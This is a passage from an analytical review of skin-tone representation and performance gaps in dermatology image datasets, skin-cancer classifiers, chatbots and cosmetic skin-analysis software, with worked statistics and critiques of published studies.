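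Google and Stanford built SCIN by recruiting members of the public through online advertisements and asking them to photograph their own skin problems. This produced more than 10,000 images, mostly of rashes and infections rather than tumours. Dermatologists judged the diagnoses from the photographs, without biopsies. The images have both Fitzpatrick and Monk labels. The makers wanted a more diverse collection, but the public they invited was mostly light-skinned, and so were the volunteers. According to İsmail Mendi and colleagues, Fitzpatrick types V and VI account for 5.27% and 0.57% of the images, which together is about 5.8%, or roughly 600 pictures. Gröger's team estimated the same share for public images as a whole.

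To include patients missing from other collections, PASSION (2024) gathered 4,901 images of 1,653 patients in Madagascar, Guinea, Malawi and Tanzania. It concentrates on eczema, scabies, impetigo and fungal infections, which are common in children. DermaCon-IN (2025) similarly collected about 5,450 images of some 3,000 patients at outpatient clinics in southern India. Doctors in both projects diagnosed mainly by examining the patient, which is normal practice for a rash. MIDAS (2025), from clinics in the United States, pairs ordinary photographs with dermoscopy images of the same lesions and includes biopsy results, so it is more useful for cancer.

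These additions are small. Even if every image in PASSION showed dark skin, they would make up 0.4% of the 1.1 million images that Gröger's team merged. Developers often pool collections. The training and test data for *DermoGPT* (2026), a model that answers questions about skin images, combine fourteen of them, including SCIN, PASSION, MIDAS and the ISIC Archive. Unless developers take fewer images from the largest collection, its mix of skin tones largely determines the pool's.

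Face image collections are short of images at both ends of the skin tone scale. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) assembled 42,313 images of 3,564 people from existing face collections and had annotators assign Monk shades. Two of those collections, FairFace and CASIA Face Africa, supplied most of the images in shades 7 to 10, but shades 1, 9 and 10 remained scarce.

### Textbooks and generated images

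STAR-ED, a program that Tadesse, Cintas and colleagues presented in 2023, automatically counts how often lighter and darker skin appear in medical teaching material. It extracts the images from a textbook file, selects those that show skin, separates the skin from the background and classifies it as types I to IV or types V to VI. In four widely used medical textbooks, types V and VI made up 10.5% of the skin images. The team developed the program on Fitzpatrick17k, which has the label errors described above, although two groups are easier to label correctly than six types. Fitzpatrick17k is also a sample of teaching material, and 13.5% of its labelled images are labelled type V or VI.

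Image generators could in principle supply any skin tone on request. Patient Care Online's *AI-Generated Dermatologic Images Show Poor Diagnostic Accuracy, Underrepresent Skin of Color* summarises a study in which Joerg and colleagues (2025) asked four generators for a photo of a person with each of 20 common skin conditions, without mentioning skin tone. Of the 4,000 images they collected, 10.2% showed dark skin. Two dermatology residents rated a random 200 for accuracy without knowing which condition each picture was supposed to show.

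| Generator | Images with dark skin | Images that showed the intended disease |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe Firefly | 38.1% | 0.94% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 6.0% | 22% |
| Midjourney | 3.9% | 12.2% |
| Stable Diffusion | 8.7% | 22.5% |

Across all four generators, about 15% of the rated images showed the intended disease. Firefly's images came closest to the range of skin tones in the US population but almost never showed the right disease, so they would be of little use for teaching students to recognize it. The accuracy figures are imprecise because they rest on roughly 50 images per generator. The images were generated in June and July 2024, and image generators have changed a great deal since.

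### What a count can show

Whether a share of dark skin counts as too low depends on the population it is compared with. Joerg's team used the US census, which records race, and found no difference between it and Firefly's 38.1%. Gröger's team used dermatology visits worldwide, which gives a share of 43.8%. For a melanoma classifier, the natural comparison might be people with melanoma, which would give a much lower share. In the United States, people of colour are roughly 20 to 30 times less likely to get melanoma than lighter-skinned people. If 40% of a population had dark skin and a twentieth of the melanoma risk of everyone else, only about 3% of its melanomas would be on dark skin. A collection that matched these patients could still have too few melanomas on dark skin for a classifier to learn from.

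For training and testing, the number of cases matters more than the share. DDI is balanced across skin tones, but if a classifier flagged 34 of the dataset's 48 cancers on the darkest skin, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would still run from about 57% to 82%.

A collection can also be balanced overall but imbalanced within each disease. Shah and colleagues kept only certain diagnoses from DDI and Fitzpatrick17k to get a clean comparison of benign and malignant lesions, which changed the balance in both collections.

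| | Types I–II | Types III–IV | Types V–VI | Lightest for each darkest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDI, all images | 208 | 241 | 207 | 1.0 |
| DDI, chosen diagnoses | 136 | 147 | 81 | 1.7 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, all images | 7,755 | 6,089 | 2,168 | 3.6 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, chosen diagnoses | 1,037 | 574 | 135 | 7.7 |

In Fitzpatrick17k, 25 of the 114 conditions have no type VI images, and the average skin type ranges from 1.8 for one form of basal cell carcinoma (a common skin cancer) to 4.3 for pityriasis rubra pilaris (a rare scaly rash). In the merged collections of Gröger and colleagues, the range of diseases shown on types I and II is still growing, while the range for types V and VI has stayed close to zero for years. Images of children with the darkest skin are almost entirely missing.

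Adding images can make this worse. If a developer added PASSION to the ISIC Archive, the share of dark skin would rise. But nearly all the new dark-skinned patients would have rashes or infections, and nearly all the patients with cancer would still be light-skinned. A network trained on the combined images could lower its error by treating dark skin as evidence against cancer. To see this in advance, the developer would need to count the patients with each combination of disease and skin tone. Counting images would not be enough, because several can show the same lesion. HAM10000, for example, has 10,015 images of only 7,470 lesions.

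## Tests of dermatology classifiers across skin tones

Image counts show what a network had the chance to learn, but measuring its performance on darker skin requires testing it on photographs with a known diagnosis and skin tone. For skin cancer, this was barely possible before 2022. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, found no earlier public test collection with biopsy-proven cancers on dark skin.

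### The Stanford test

They therefore built DDI, the set of 656 photographs of biopsied lesions from Stanford, and tested three existing classifiers on it. ModelDerm, which the team could use only over the internet, was trained mainly on ordinary photographs of white and Asian patients. DeepDerm was the team's reconstruction of a well-known 2017 classifier, trained on both ordinary and dermoscopy pictures. The third had the same design as DeepDerm but was trained only on the dermoscopy pictures in HAM10000.

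The team matched each lesion on skin of type V or VI with a lesion of the same diagnosis on skin of type I or II, in a patient of the same sex and within ten years of the same age. The two diagnoses also had to fall within three years of each other, because phone cameras improve. Where no exact match existed, the team used a lesion from a similar category and kept the proportion of cancers equal. The two groups were almost equal in size, with 49 cancers on the lightest skin and 48 on the darkest. The team did not match the images of types III and IV, so the main comparison leaves them out.

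| AUROC | Own test images | All of DDI | Types I–II | Types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| HAM10000 model | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Three dermatologists | – | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

Every model did far worse on DDI than on its own test images, across all skin tones. DDI is a hard test because it contains only lesions that a doctor found suspicious enough to biopsy, and the HAM10000 model was trained without ordinary photographs. Each model also ranked lesions less accurately on dark skin, scoring 0.09 to 0.15 lower. DeepDerm's 0.50 on types V and VI is chance level. The agreement among the three models is weaker evidence than it may seem, because all three were tested on the same images and would all score lower if those images happened to be unusually difficult.

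The three dermatologists, who had between 5 and 27 years' experience, judged each lesion as benign or malignant from the photograph alone. In a clinic, they can also touch the lesion and ask about its history. Many training sets get their labels from photographs alone, so if dermatologists miss more cancers in photographs of dark skin, a model trained on their labels will learn to miss them too.

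The paper's main text reports their sensitivity, one of the study's best-known results, as 72% on the lightest skin and 59% on the darkest, but the supplement reports 84% and 40%. The supplement is almost certainly right, because the reported p-value, about 9 in a million, fits a drop from 84% to 40% in groups of this size but not a drop from 72% to 59%.

The team kept the cut-off that suited each model's original test images, as a company selling the product would probably do. ModelDerm then flagged 41% of the cancers on the lightest skin and 12% of those on the darkest, while DeepDerm flagged 69% and 23%. The HAM10000 model flagged only 2% and 6% because it called nearly everything benign, but it would look the fairest of the three if they were judged only by the difference in sensitivity.

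### Which cancers were on dark skin

The matching kept the share of cancers equal but could not do the same for the kinds of cancer. Common cancers such as basal cell carcinoma or melanoma made up 42 of the 49 cancers on the lightest skin but only 16 of the 48 on the darkest. Most of the rest on the darkest skin were diseases that few classifiers had been trained on, such as mycosis fungoides (a lymphoma of the skin), Kaposi sarcoma, and tumours that had spread to the skin from elsewhere. The percentages in the supplement are precise enough to work out how many of each kind the models and the dermatologists flagged.

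| Cancers flagged | Common, types I–II | Common, types V–VI | Uncommon, types I–II | Uncommon, types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 19 of 42 | 4 of 16 | 1 of 7 | 2 of 32 |
| DeepDerm | 30 of 42 | 5 of 16 | 4 of 7 | 6 of 32 |
| Dermatologists | 39 of 42 | 10 of 16 | 2 of 7 | 9 of 32 |

The dermatologists flagged just under 30% of uncommon cancers in each group. If the mix of cancers on dark skin had matched the mix on light skin, and their success rate for each kind of cancer on dark skin had stayed the same, they would have flagged about 58% of the cancers on dark skin instead of 40%. The mix therefore accounts for roughly 18 of the 44 percentage points between the groups. For DeepDerm it accounts for only about 7 of 46, so most of that model's gap remains even between patients with common cancers. These estimates rest on only 16 common cancers on dark skin.

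On common diseases, ModelDerm's gap in ranking disappeared, with an AUROC of 0.68 for the lightest skin and 0.70 for the darkest. Its sensitivity was still 45% for the lightest skin and 25% for the darkest, and its specificity was 77% and 88%. A single cut-off produces this pattern when one group's scores are all lower, and a lower cut-off for dark skin might correct it. But the 25% comes from 4 of 16 cancers, and its 95% confidence interval, from about 10% to 49%, is too wide to use for setting a cut-off. Unlike ModelDerm, DeepDerm and the HAM10000 model still had a ranking gap on common diseases (AUROC 0.64 against 0.55, and 0.75 against 0.62), which fine-tuning on DDI images later closed in both.

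The team also checked whether rulers and pen marks in the photographs could explain the results. Only DeepDerm did worse on marked photographs, and the darkest skin had fewer of these, so the marks can't explain DeepDerm's gap between skin tones.

DDI has since become a standard test, and studies that use it share its limits. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* tested phone apps on 102 DDI images, a sample it describes as small. The study had to exclude Aysa, a popular app, because the app asks for the patient's age and symptoms, which DDI does not include.

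### Training on some skin types and testing on others

DDI can show that a model does worse on dark skin, but not whether its training images are the cause. Groh and colleagues investigated this in the 2021 paper that introduced Fitzpatrick17k. They trained the same network three times, each time on two neighbouring skin types, and tested it on the other four. The network had to choose among 114 conditions, so guessing would be right 0.9% of the time.

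| Trained on | Training images | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types I–II | 7,755 | – | – | 15.9% | 14.2% | 10.1% | 9.0% |
| Types III–IV | 6,089 | 10.0% | 13.0% | – | – | 21.1% | 12.1% |
| Types V–VI | 2,168 | 4.4% | 5.5% | 9.1% | 12.9% | – | – |

In every row, accuracy falls as the test skin tone gets further from the training skin tone. This holds in both directions, so a network trained only on dark skin does badly on pale skin, although its smaller training set must explain some of its low scores.

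Two features of Fitzpatrick17k probably exaggerate the pattern. First, different conditions tend to appear on different skin types, so a network trained on types V and VI has also had little practice with the diseases common in the type I images. Second, in about 600 of the pairs of near-identical images that Abhishek's team later found, the two labels were exactly one skin type apart. When the labels were II and III, one copy went into training and the other into the test as an image of the neighbouring type, so the network could classify it correctly from memory. Nobody knows how much of the advantage on neighbouring types comes from these duplicates, but rerunning the experiment on the cleaned collection would show this.

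When the team instead trained on a random 80% of the images across all skin types, no such pattern appeared. Accuracy was 15.8% for type I, 16.9% for type II, 22.2% for type III, 24.1% for type IV, 28.9% for type V and 15.5% for type VI. The network did best on type V, which has about a third as many images as type II. The result also depended on the atlas. A network trained on DermaAmin and tested on Atlas Dermatologico did best on type I (40.1%), but with the atlases swapped it did worst on type I (6.6%). Differences this large between image sources can easily hide or imitate an effect of skin tone.

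### The pooled estimate

Tjiu and Lu (2025), in *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, tried to combine the evidence up to October 2025. They found 18 studies with more than 70,000 test images in total, and used six of the studies to compare skin tones. The pooled AUROC was 0.89 for Fitzpatrick types I to III and 0.82 for types IV to VI.

A gap of 0.07 is plausible and smaller than the gaps in DDI, but the number deserves little weight. Few studies record skin type, so the review's protocol allowed it to be inferred from words such as "Asian" or, failing that, from the country. The review gives Taiwan as an example and treats it as roughly types III and IV, which fall on opposite sides of its dividing line between skin tone groups. The pooled analysis was supposed to include only studies with verifiable results for each group, but the review's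 table marks two of the six pooled studies as using a proxy for skin tone.

The entries for individual studies also contain errors. The review lists DDI with 1,850 images and an AUROC of 0.90, but the dataset has 656 images and no model scored above 0.67 on it before fine-tuning. Daneshjou's team reported separate results only for types I–II and types V–VI, so a reader could not get a figure for types I–III from their paper. The skin tone plot shows an AUROC for another study, although the review says elsewhere that this study reported only accuracy. Someone would have to redo the pooling from the original papers before the 0.07 could serve as an estimate.

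### Where the line between light and dark falls

The six Fitzpatrick types have no natural dividing line between lighter and darker skin, and researchers have divided them in several places. *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations* usefully tests whether models still do worse on darker skin after training on equal numbers of images, but it uses one of the stranger groupings, comparing types I to III with types IV and V and leaving out type VI, the darkest.

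The choice of line can change the answer. The table below applies four lines to the accuracies from the random split of Fitzpatrick17k, on the assumption that the test images had the same mix of skin types as the whole collection.

| Lighter group | Darker group | Who uses the line | Accuracy, lighter | Accuracy, darker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I–II | V–VI | Daneshjou and colleagues | 16.5% | 24.9% |
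| I–III | IV–VI | Tjiu and Lu | 18.2% | 24.5% |
| I–IV | V–VI | STAR-ED, in its count of textbook images | 19.4% | 24.9% |
| I–V | VI | For comparison only | 20.3% | 15.5% |

With any of the three lines in use, the model looks better on darker skin, by between 6 and 8 points. Moving the line to separate type VI from everyone else turns this into a deficit of 5 points for the darkest skin. Type V has more than twice as many images as type VI, and in a merged group its high accuracy hides the low accuracy of type VI. (Only about 150 test images were of type VI, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from 10% to 22%.)

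Splitting the scale between types III and IV also makes the darker group lighter, because it includes type IV. In Fitzpatrick17k, more than half of the images in types IV to VI are type IV, so a result for "darker skin" based on this split mostly reflects moderate brown skin. Reporting all six types separately would avoid the problem, but researchers usually have too few cases to do so, which is why they merge types.

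### Skin tone or disease

Patients with different skin tones tend to arrive with different diseases, and a classifier can do worse on one group for that reason alone. Suppose a model recognises 80% of eczema cases and 40% of fungal infections at every skin tone. If three quarters of the lighter-skinned patients have eczema and the rest have a fungal infection, the model is right for 70% of them. If the proportions are reversed among darker-skinned patients, it is right for 50%, a gap of 20 points.

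*Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and Stanford, is the largest attempt to separate the two causes. It used 2,500 cases that 22 clinics around San Francisco had sent to Stanford's dermatologists for advice between 2015 and 2021. Google's model, trained on 41,290 other cases, used up to six photographs and 25 items of information about each patient to rank 419 possible conditions. The reference standard was the judgement of three dermatologists who saw the same material.

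The model's top-3 accuracy was 74% on photographs taken by clinic staff and 71% on those taken by patients. The Stanford dermatologists who originally handled the cases scored 79% and 87%, respectively. In a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed, age, sex and skin type were not associated with the model's errors. The model made more errors on cases on which the three dermatologists disagreed, and its accuracy varied by disease category.

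The Stanford cases had a higher proportion of infections and a lower proportion of eczema, acne and psoriasis than the training data. When the team picked 500 cases from each set of photographs to match the training mix, the model's accuracy rose to 84% on staff photographs and 79% on patients' own. The team then tried to adapt the model to Stanford's mix, testing each method on the same held-out cases.

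| Adaptation | Staff photographs | Patients' photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 69.7% |
| Recalibrate the scores | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| Retrain on old cases resampled to the Stanford mix | 78.1% | 78.4% |
| Retrain with a random fifth of Stanford cases added | 74.2% | 77.1% |
| Retrain with a fifth chosen to favour unfamiliar conditions, then recalibrate | 85.3% | 83.1% |
| The same, but retrain only the last layer | 85.9% | 84.2% |

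Recalibration changes how a network's raw scores become probabilities without changing the network itself. The team used a fifth of the Stanford cases to fit the adjustment for 11 broad disease categories, so that the model's probabilities would better match the mix of diseases among Stanford's patients. A clinic could do this cheaply. Adding Stanford cases to the training data helped much more when the team favoured conditions that were rare in the original data than when it chose cases at random, which supports its view that diseases missing from the training data caused most of the errors.

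The evidence on skin tone is much weaker. Only 63 cases were labelled type V or VI, 53 with photographs taken by staff and 10 with photographs taken by patients, and 536 cases had no skin type label. If the model was right on about 73% of cases overall, a simple comparison of those 63 cases with the rest would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 16 percentage points. It would most likely have missed a gap of 10 points, which would matter a great deal to patients. Rikhye and colleagues call for tests on a more diverse population.

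The study's design could also have hidden a gap between skin tones. Skin type was one of the 25 items the model received, so it may have learned to adjust for it, which software that sees only a photograph can't do. The panel that set the correct answers also worked from photographs, and Daneshjou's team had found that dermatologists were less reliable on dark skin when they did so. If the panel and the model missed the same disease, the study would have scored the model as correct.

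In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how a change of diseases and a change of skin tone each affect accuracy, using only public images. They took four networks, left their weights unchanged, and trained a simple classifier on the numbers each network produced for an image. They measured balanced accuracy, the share of correct answers averaged over the categories. A network trained on the large skin cancer archives scored 0.62 on pictures like those it was trained on and 0.21 on SCIN, the collection of phone pictures from the public. The SCIN task was to sort rashes, infections and other problems into seven categories, and guessing would score 0.14. On DDI, the difference between the best and worst skin type groups was 0.10 to 0.18, depending on the network. They conclude that the change of diseases lowers accuracy more than the change of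 skin tone.

The comparison favours that conclusion in several ways. SCIN differs from the cancer archives in its cameras as well as its diseases, because the archives hold mostly dermoscopy pictures, so some of the fall from 0.62 to 0.21 comes from the change of camera. The skin tone test on DDI had only 55 to 77 images per group, and with groups that small, the best and worst scores will differ by chance even if the model is fair. Kunwor and colleagues call this test underpowered, and the cancer network did worst on the lightest group while a general-purpose network called DINOv3 did worst on the darkest. The gap of 0.18 is also not obviously small. The DDI task is only to tell benign lesions from malignant ones, so guessing scores 0.5, and 0.18 is more than a third of the distance from guessing to a perfect score.

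The evidence for their other finding is stronger. Without training a classifier, they checked whether each network represented pictures of the same condition similarly. The cancer network did this well for cancers but hardly better than chance for SCIN's rashes and infections, whereas a network trained on a broad range of skin images did it moderately well for both. So the cancer network failed on SCIN not only because it lacked a label for eczema, but also because it had not learned to distinguish between rashes.

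Disease mix clearly causes a large part of the errors when a classifier moves to a new clinic. It is less clear whether dark skin adds errors within the same disease, but the common cancers in DDI suggest that it does. DeepDerm flagged 30 of 42 on the lightest skin and 5 of 16 on the darkest, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Developers need to know the cause to choose between collecting more pictures of missing diseases and more pictures of familiar diseases on dark skin. The cause matters less to patients, because if those with dark skin have more of the diseases that the model handles badly, they still get more wrong answers, even if a regression attributes the errors to disease rather than skin tone.

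### Chatbots and vision-language models

The models described so far return a score or a ranked list from a fixed set of diagnoses. Vision-language models take images and text and answer in sentences. General chatbots now work this way, so anyone can send one a photograph of a mole. Early tests used GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced. In one test, GPT-4 changed its verdict on a benign mole when the skin around it was darkened. Because the mole stayed the same, differences in disease mix can't explain the change. But one changed answer doesn't show how often this happens, and darkening the skin also lowers the contrast at the mole's edge, which a careful doctor would also consider.

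*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers asked commercial models to judge whether lesions were malignant or benign. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt made the models better on skin of types V and VI and worse on types I and II. The 2026 study followed up by testing a small open model, OpenFlamingo, for shortcuts, meaning features that influence the answer but aren't part of the disease. It confirmed one shortcut by adding blue and purple skin markings to generated pictures of plain skin. Doctors often draw on skin with a surgical pen before a biopsy, so such marks can accompany suspicious lesions. In DDI, the marks are less frequent on the darkest skin, so a chatbot that relied on them could show a gap between skin tones unrelated to how well it classifies lesions on dark skin.

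*Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that processes each picture with different sets of weights depending on the patient's skin type. Its reported accuracy was 55.0% on type V and 54.9% on type VI, compared with 30.6% and 26.0% for GPT-4o mini, a cheaper relative of GPT-4, and 30.9% and 28.1% for Google's medical model MedGemma 1.5. SkinGPT-R1's worst-group performance on Fitzpatrick17k was 41.4%. If that comes from the same test, the worst group must have been one of the four lighter types, the reverse of the usual gap. The comparison is also affected by the duplicate images and doubtful labels in Fitzpatrick17k, and the model's developers ran it themselves.

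Another specialised system, presented in *SkinGPT-X* (2026), did less well on DDI. It uses several AI agents that work on each case together, and it beat four rivals, including MedGemma and PanDerm, on four collections. Its accuracy on a version of DDI was 35.8%. The paper attributes the difficulty to DDI's diverse skin tones, but DDI also has many uncommon diseases, and an overall score doesn't separate the two effects.

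In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (September 2026) tested two newer general models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and an older one, GPT-4o mini, for comparison. They left out the makers' most expensive models because of cost. They used 78 SCIN cases that three dermatologists had each diagnosed. Holding out one dermatologist at a time, they compared how often that dermatologist and each model agreed with the other two dermatologists. On the strictest measure, whether the first answer matched the pair's leading diagnosis, Gemini scored 29.1% and the dermatologists 28.6%. On the loosest, whether any answer matched any diagnosis that either of the pair had listed, Gemini scored 68.4% and the dermatologists 74.4%. Agreement among the dermatologists was low partly because the selection favoured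 harder cases.

About 23% of these patients, or 18 people, said they had type V or VI skin. Dolphin and Knowles did not report results by skin type, and 18 people would have been too few for a precise estimate. If a model had matched the leading diagnosis in 5 of the 18 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its match rate would have run from about 13% to 51%. They also tried adding patient information, including skin type, age and symptoms, to the prompt. Claude's agreement with the dermatologists improved on all four of their measures, while Gemini's got worse on all four. Because they added all the information together, the effect of skin type can't be separated from the rest.

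They also asked each model to rate its confidence in its first answer from one to five. The average was just above four for all three models and barely differed between cases the dermatologists found easy and those they found hard. Sending every low-confidence case to a doctor would therefore do little to protect patients with dark skin, because these models would seldom rate their confidence low.

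## Validation studies of beauty skin analysis

A biopsy can't confirm a pore or wrinkle score, so companies test skin analysis software against people's opinions or another machine. How the software produces its score partly determines how much these tests show about its performance on darker skin.

### How a skin score is made

For *AI-Based Grading of Facial Aging Signs and Prediction of Visible Age* (2026), Flament, Bokaris and colleagues at L'Oréal, the French cosmetics company, photographed 468 women in Dallas and Phoenix under standard lighting. Fifteen trained experts, some of them dermatologists, graded 13 signs of ageing on each face, such as crow's feet, sagging, pores and dark spots. They graded each sign by finding the closest match in a skin atlas, a set of reference photographs showing the sign from absent to severe. The average of the fifteen grades served as the reference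 standard, so a face could have a reference score of 2.4 even though each expert gave a whole number.

To score a new face, a program finds landmarks such as the tip of the nose and the inner corners of the eyes. It uses them to crop the area of the photograph where each sign appears, then passes each crop to a separate neural network trained to predict the experts' average score for that sign.

VISIA, Canfield Scientific's camera system for clinics, gives three numbers for each skin sign. *The mechanism and application of computer‐assisted full facial skin imaging systems* explains that the feature count is the number of pores or spots detected, while the absolute score also accounts for their size and intensity. The percentile compares the person with people of the same sex, age and skin type in the system's database. A rival app from the Taiwanese company Perfect Corp also gives percentiles,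 but compares people of the same age. A pore score of 70 in the app means the person's pores are better than those of 70% of people their age.

How much skin tone bias affects a person's percentile score depends on the comparison group. Suppose the software exaggerates pores on dark skin by the same amount for everyone. If it ranks people only against others of the same skin type, the error doesn't change anyone's rank. If it ranks everyone of the same age together, dark-skinned customers get worse scores than they should and may be advised to buy a pore treatment. Comparing within a skin type, however, requires a database with enough dark-skinned people of each age. Percentiles also vary more than absolute scores between repeated photographs. *Assessment of the reproducibility and accuracy of the Visia complexion analysis camera*, a study summary reposted by VISIA's maker, Canfield Scientific,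 recommends absolute scores for that reason.

### Perfect Corp's pore detector

Perfect Corp's technology also runs inside other companies' products. In Neutrogena's Skin360, Perfect Corp's network analyses the selfie and a Johnson & Johnson algorithm recommends products, according to Fortune's *Face scanning AI apps are giving cosmetics companies deeper connections* (2024).

Dermatologists at Wake Forest University had compared Perfect Corp's app with VISIA and found that the app agreed better with a physician than VISIA did on every feature except pores. The company then retrained its pore detector with a larger network and 70,000 faces. In *Validity of facial skin analysis pore detection*, Gantz, Arellano Zameza and colleagues (2024) tested the new detector on 54 people, photographed with an iPad under uniform lighting. Nineteen had Fitzpatrick types I or II, 18 had types III or IV, and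 17 had types V or VI.

The team numbered the photographs and compared each one with the next. One dermatologist said which person in each pair had worse pores. The team counted a pair as agreement if the software gave that person the lower percentile, and left out pairs with tied scores. Guessing would agree with the dermatologist half the time. The new detector came in four versions, A to D, with slightly different settings. The table gives the number of pairs that fits each published percentage.

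| Pairs in agreement with the dermatologist | Types I–II | Types III–IV | Types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISIA | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | 10 of 15 (66.7%) | 7 of 16 (43.8%) |
| Old detector | 11 of 17 (64.7%) | 8 of 16 (50.0%) | 8 of 15 (53.3%) |
| Version A | 10 of 18 (55.6%) | 11 of 16 (68.8%) | 9 of 15 (60.0%) |
| Version B | 7 of 18 (38.9%) | 8 of 15 (53.3%) | 7 of 16 (43.8%) |
| Version C | 13 of 17 (76.5%) | 8 of 15 (53.3%) | 8 of 15 (53.3%) |
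| Version D | 13 of 17 (76.5%) | 10 of 16 (62.5%) | 10 of 15 (66.7%) |

On the darkest skin, the improvement from 53.3% to 66.7% comes from two more pairs out of 15. The 95% confidence intervals, about 30% to 75% for the old detector and 42% to 85% for version D, mostly overlap. The true uncertainty is larger because most people appear in two pairs.

The team also chose version D as the best after testing all four versions on the same people. A program that guessed would get at least ten of 15 pairs right about 15% of the time. If four independent programs all guessed, the chance that at least one did this well would be 48%. The chance is probably lower here because the four versions share most of their design, but the team still needed to confirm the result on a new group of people.

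Gantz and colleagues' data suggest that the pore detector improved across skin types, with version D agreeing with the dermatologist on 33 of 48 pairs, up from 27 for the old detector. Agreement rose by two pairs in both the lightest and the darkest group, and the gap between those groups went from 11.4 percentage points to 9.8. These results don't support the team's conclusions that the update closed the gap between lighter and darker skin and that every feature the app measures now performs equally across skin types. The study tested only pores, and by the team's own account the earlier disagreement over pores had been worst on types I to IV, not on the darkest skin.

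Even a larger study of this kind would not detect whether the software scored everyone with dark skin as having worse pores, because it checks only the ranking, like an AUROC calculated within one group. Also, only one dermatologist rated the pairs. If two dermatologists would agree on only 70% of pairs, 66.7% is close to the best that any software could do.

VISIA has the largest gap in the table, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The paper calls VISIA the "gold standard", but on types V and VI it agreed with the dermatologist no more often than a coin toss would. Some of the published support for the device is weak. Henseler's *Validation of the Visia® Camera System for skin analysis* (2022) studied 19 women and checked whether VISIA's three measurements correlated with one another, which tests consistency rather than accuracy.

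An outside group should repeat the Wake Forest study, because a Perfect Corp. marketing page quotes two of the study's authors, Steven Feldman and Sarah Taylor, praising an earlier test of the app ("We were impressed"). The quotes don't mean the company paid them, and Perfect Corp. was not among the companies, about thirty in all, with which the lead investigator disclosed links.

### Pigmentation in L'Oréal's studies

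L'Oréal's researchers have produced separate atlases for European, Asian, African American and Indian skin. Grading dark skin against photographs of pale skin would make little sense, and some signs appear mainly in one group. The company's scoring system for African women covers small dark growths called dermatosis papulosa nigra and patches that have lost pigment. The 2026 study in Dallas and Phoenix graded neither sign, although 125 of its 468 women had African ancestry.

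The company's largest comparison with dermatologists used selfies from 1,041 women in the United States. In *Accuracy and clinical relevance of an automated, algorithm-based analysis of facial signs*, Flament, Jiang and colleagues had 50 dermatologists grade seven facial signs. The correlation between the software's grades and the dermatologists', where 1 is perfect, was at least 0.75 for five signs, 0.63 for pores and 0.40 for pigmentation. At 0.40, the dermatologists' grades explain only about 16% of the variation in the software's. Agreement on pigmentation was weakest for the darkest skin. The pigmentation result is the most useful in the company's published work, because it comes from a large and varied group and the company had no commercial reason to want it.

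In *Objective and automatic grading system of facial signs from selfie pictures*, Flament, Zhang and colleagues (2022) collected selfies in Pretoria from 306 South African women with skin types V and VI. Software graded 15 facial signs in the selfies. Wrinkle grades rose steadily with age, but pigmentation grades did not.

| Average score (range of scale) | 20s | 30s | 40s | 50s | 60s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
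| Forehead wrinkles (0–6) | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.58 | 2.14 |
| Folds from nose to mouth (0–6) | 0.99 | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.67 | 2.97 |
| Density of dark spots (0–6) | 2.30 | 2.19 | 2.07 | 2.09 | 2.03 |
| Darkness around the eyes (0–4) | 1.25 | 1.29 | 1.46 | 1.47 | 1.39 |
| Small dark growths (0–6) | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

Flament's team calls the pigmentation results "erratic" and suggests that either pigmentation changes very little over these women's lives or the software can't measure it well, because a small dark spot stands out less against dark skin, which also makes human graders disagree. No dermatologist graded these selfies, so the study can't distinguish between the two explanations. Poor measurement seems the better explanation, at least in part, because small dark growths normally become more common with age, yet their score is flat from the thirties onwards. The weak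 correlation in the American study also suggests poor measurement.

The South African team also compared 15 signs between women who avoided the sun and women who didn't, in each of five age groups. Four of the 75 differences were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, although three were in women over 60 and in the expected direction.

ModiFace, the L'Oréal subsidiary that builds the software, advertises on its page *Excellence in Skin Analysis Backed By Scientific Studies* that the score is within one point of the dermatologists' average in over 90% of cases, mostly on scales from 0 to 7. This test is easy to pass for a sign that varies little. Among the South African women in their thirties, the software's scores for dark spots had a standard deviation of only about a third of a point. If dermatologists' grades varied as little, a program that gave every woman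 a 2.2 regardless of her photograph would be within one point nearly every time.

The 2026 study reports a stricter measure, the share of scores within half a grade of the experts' average. For dark spots it was 84% for women of African ancestry, 87% for East Asian women and 92% for women of European ancestry. The largest difference was in frown lines between the eyebrows, at 77% for African ancestry and 96% for European, while for crow's feet the software did better on women of African ancestry (94% against 78%). The test set held only a tenth of the women, including about 13 of African ancestry, so differences this large could come from two or three unusual faces. The study did not test the software on an outside group. The software's average error for spots rose from 0.23 of a grade to 0.88 in photographs taken with polarised light, which cuts the shine from the skin.

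Flament and colleagues add that the software's errors were two to three times smaller than those of the experts. The comparison favors the software because each expert had to give a whole number, while the software could answer in fractions and had been trained to predict the average itself. Even someone who rounded the true average to the nearest grade would be off by about a quarter of a grade. Judging by the experts' errors, spots on women of African ancestry were the hardest item to grade. Individual experts came within half a grade of the panel's average only 46% of the time, compared with 55% for women of European ancestry.

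### Who does the testing

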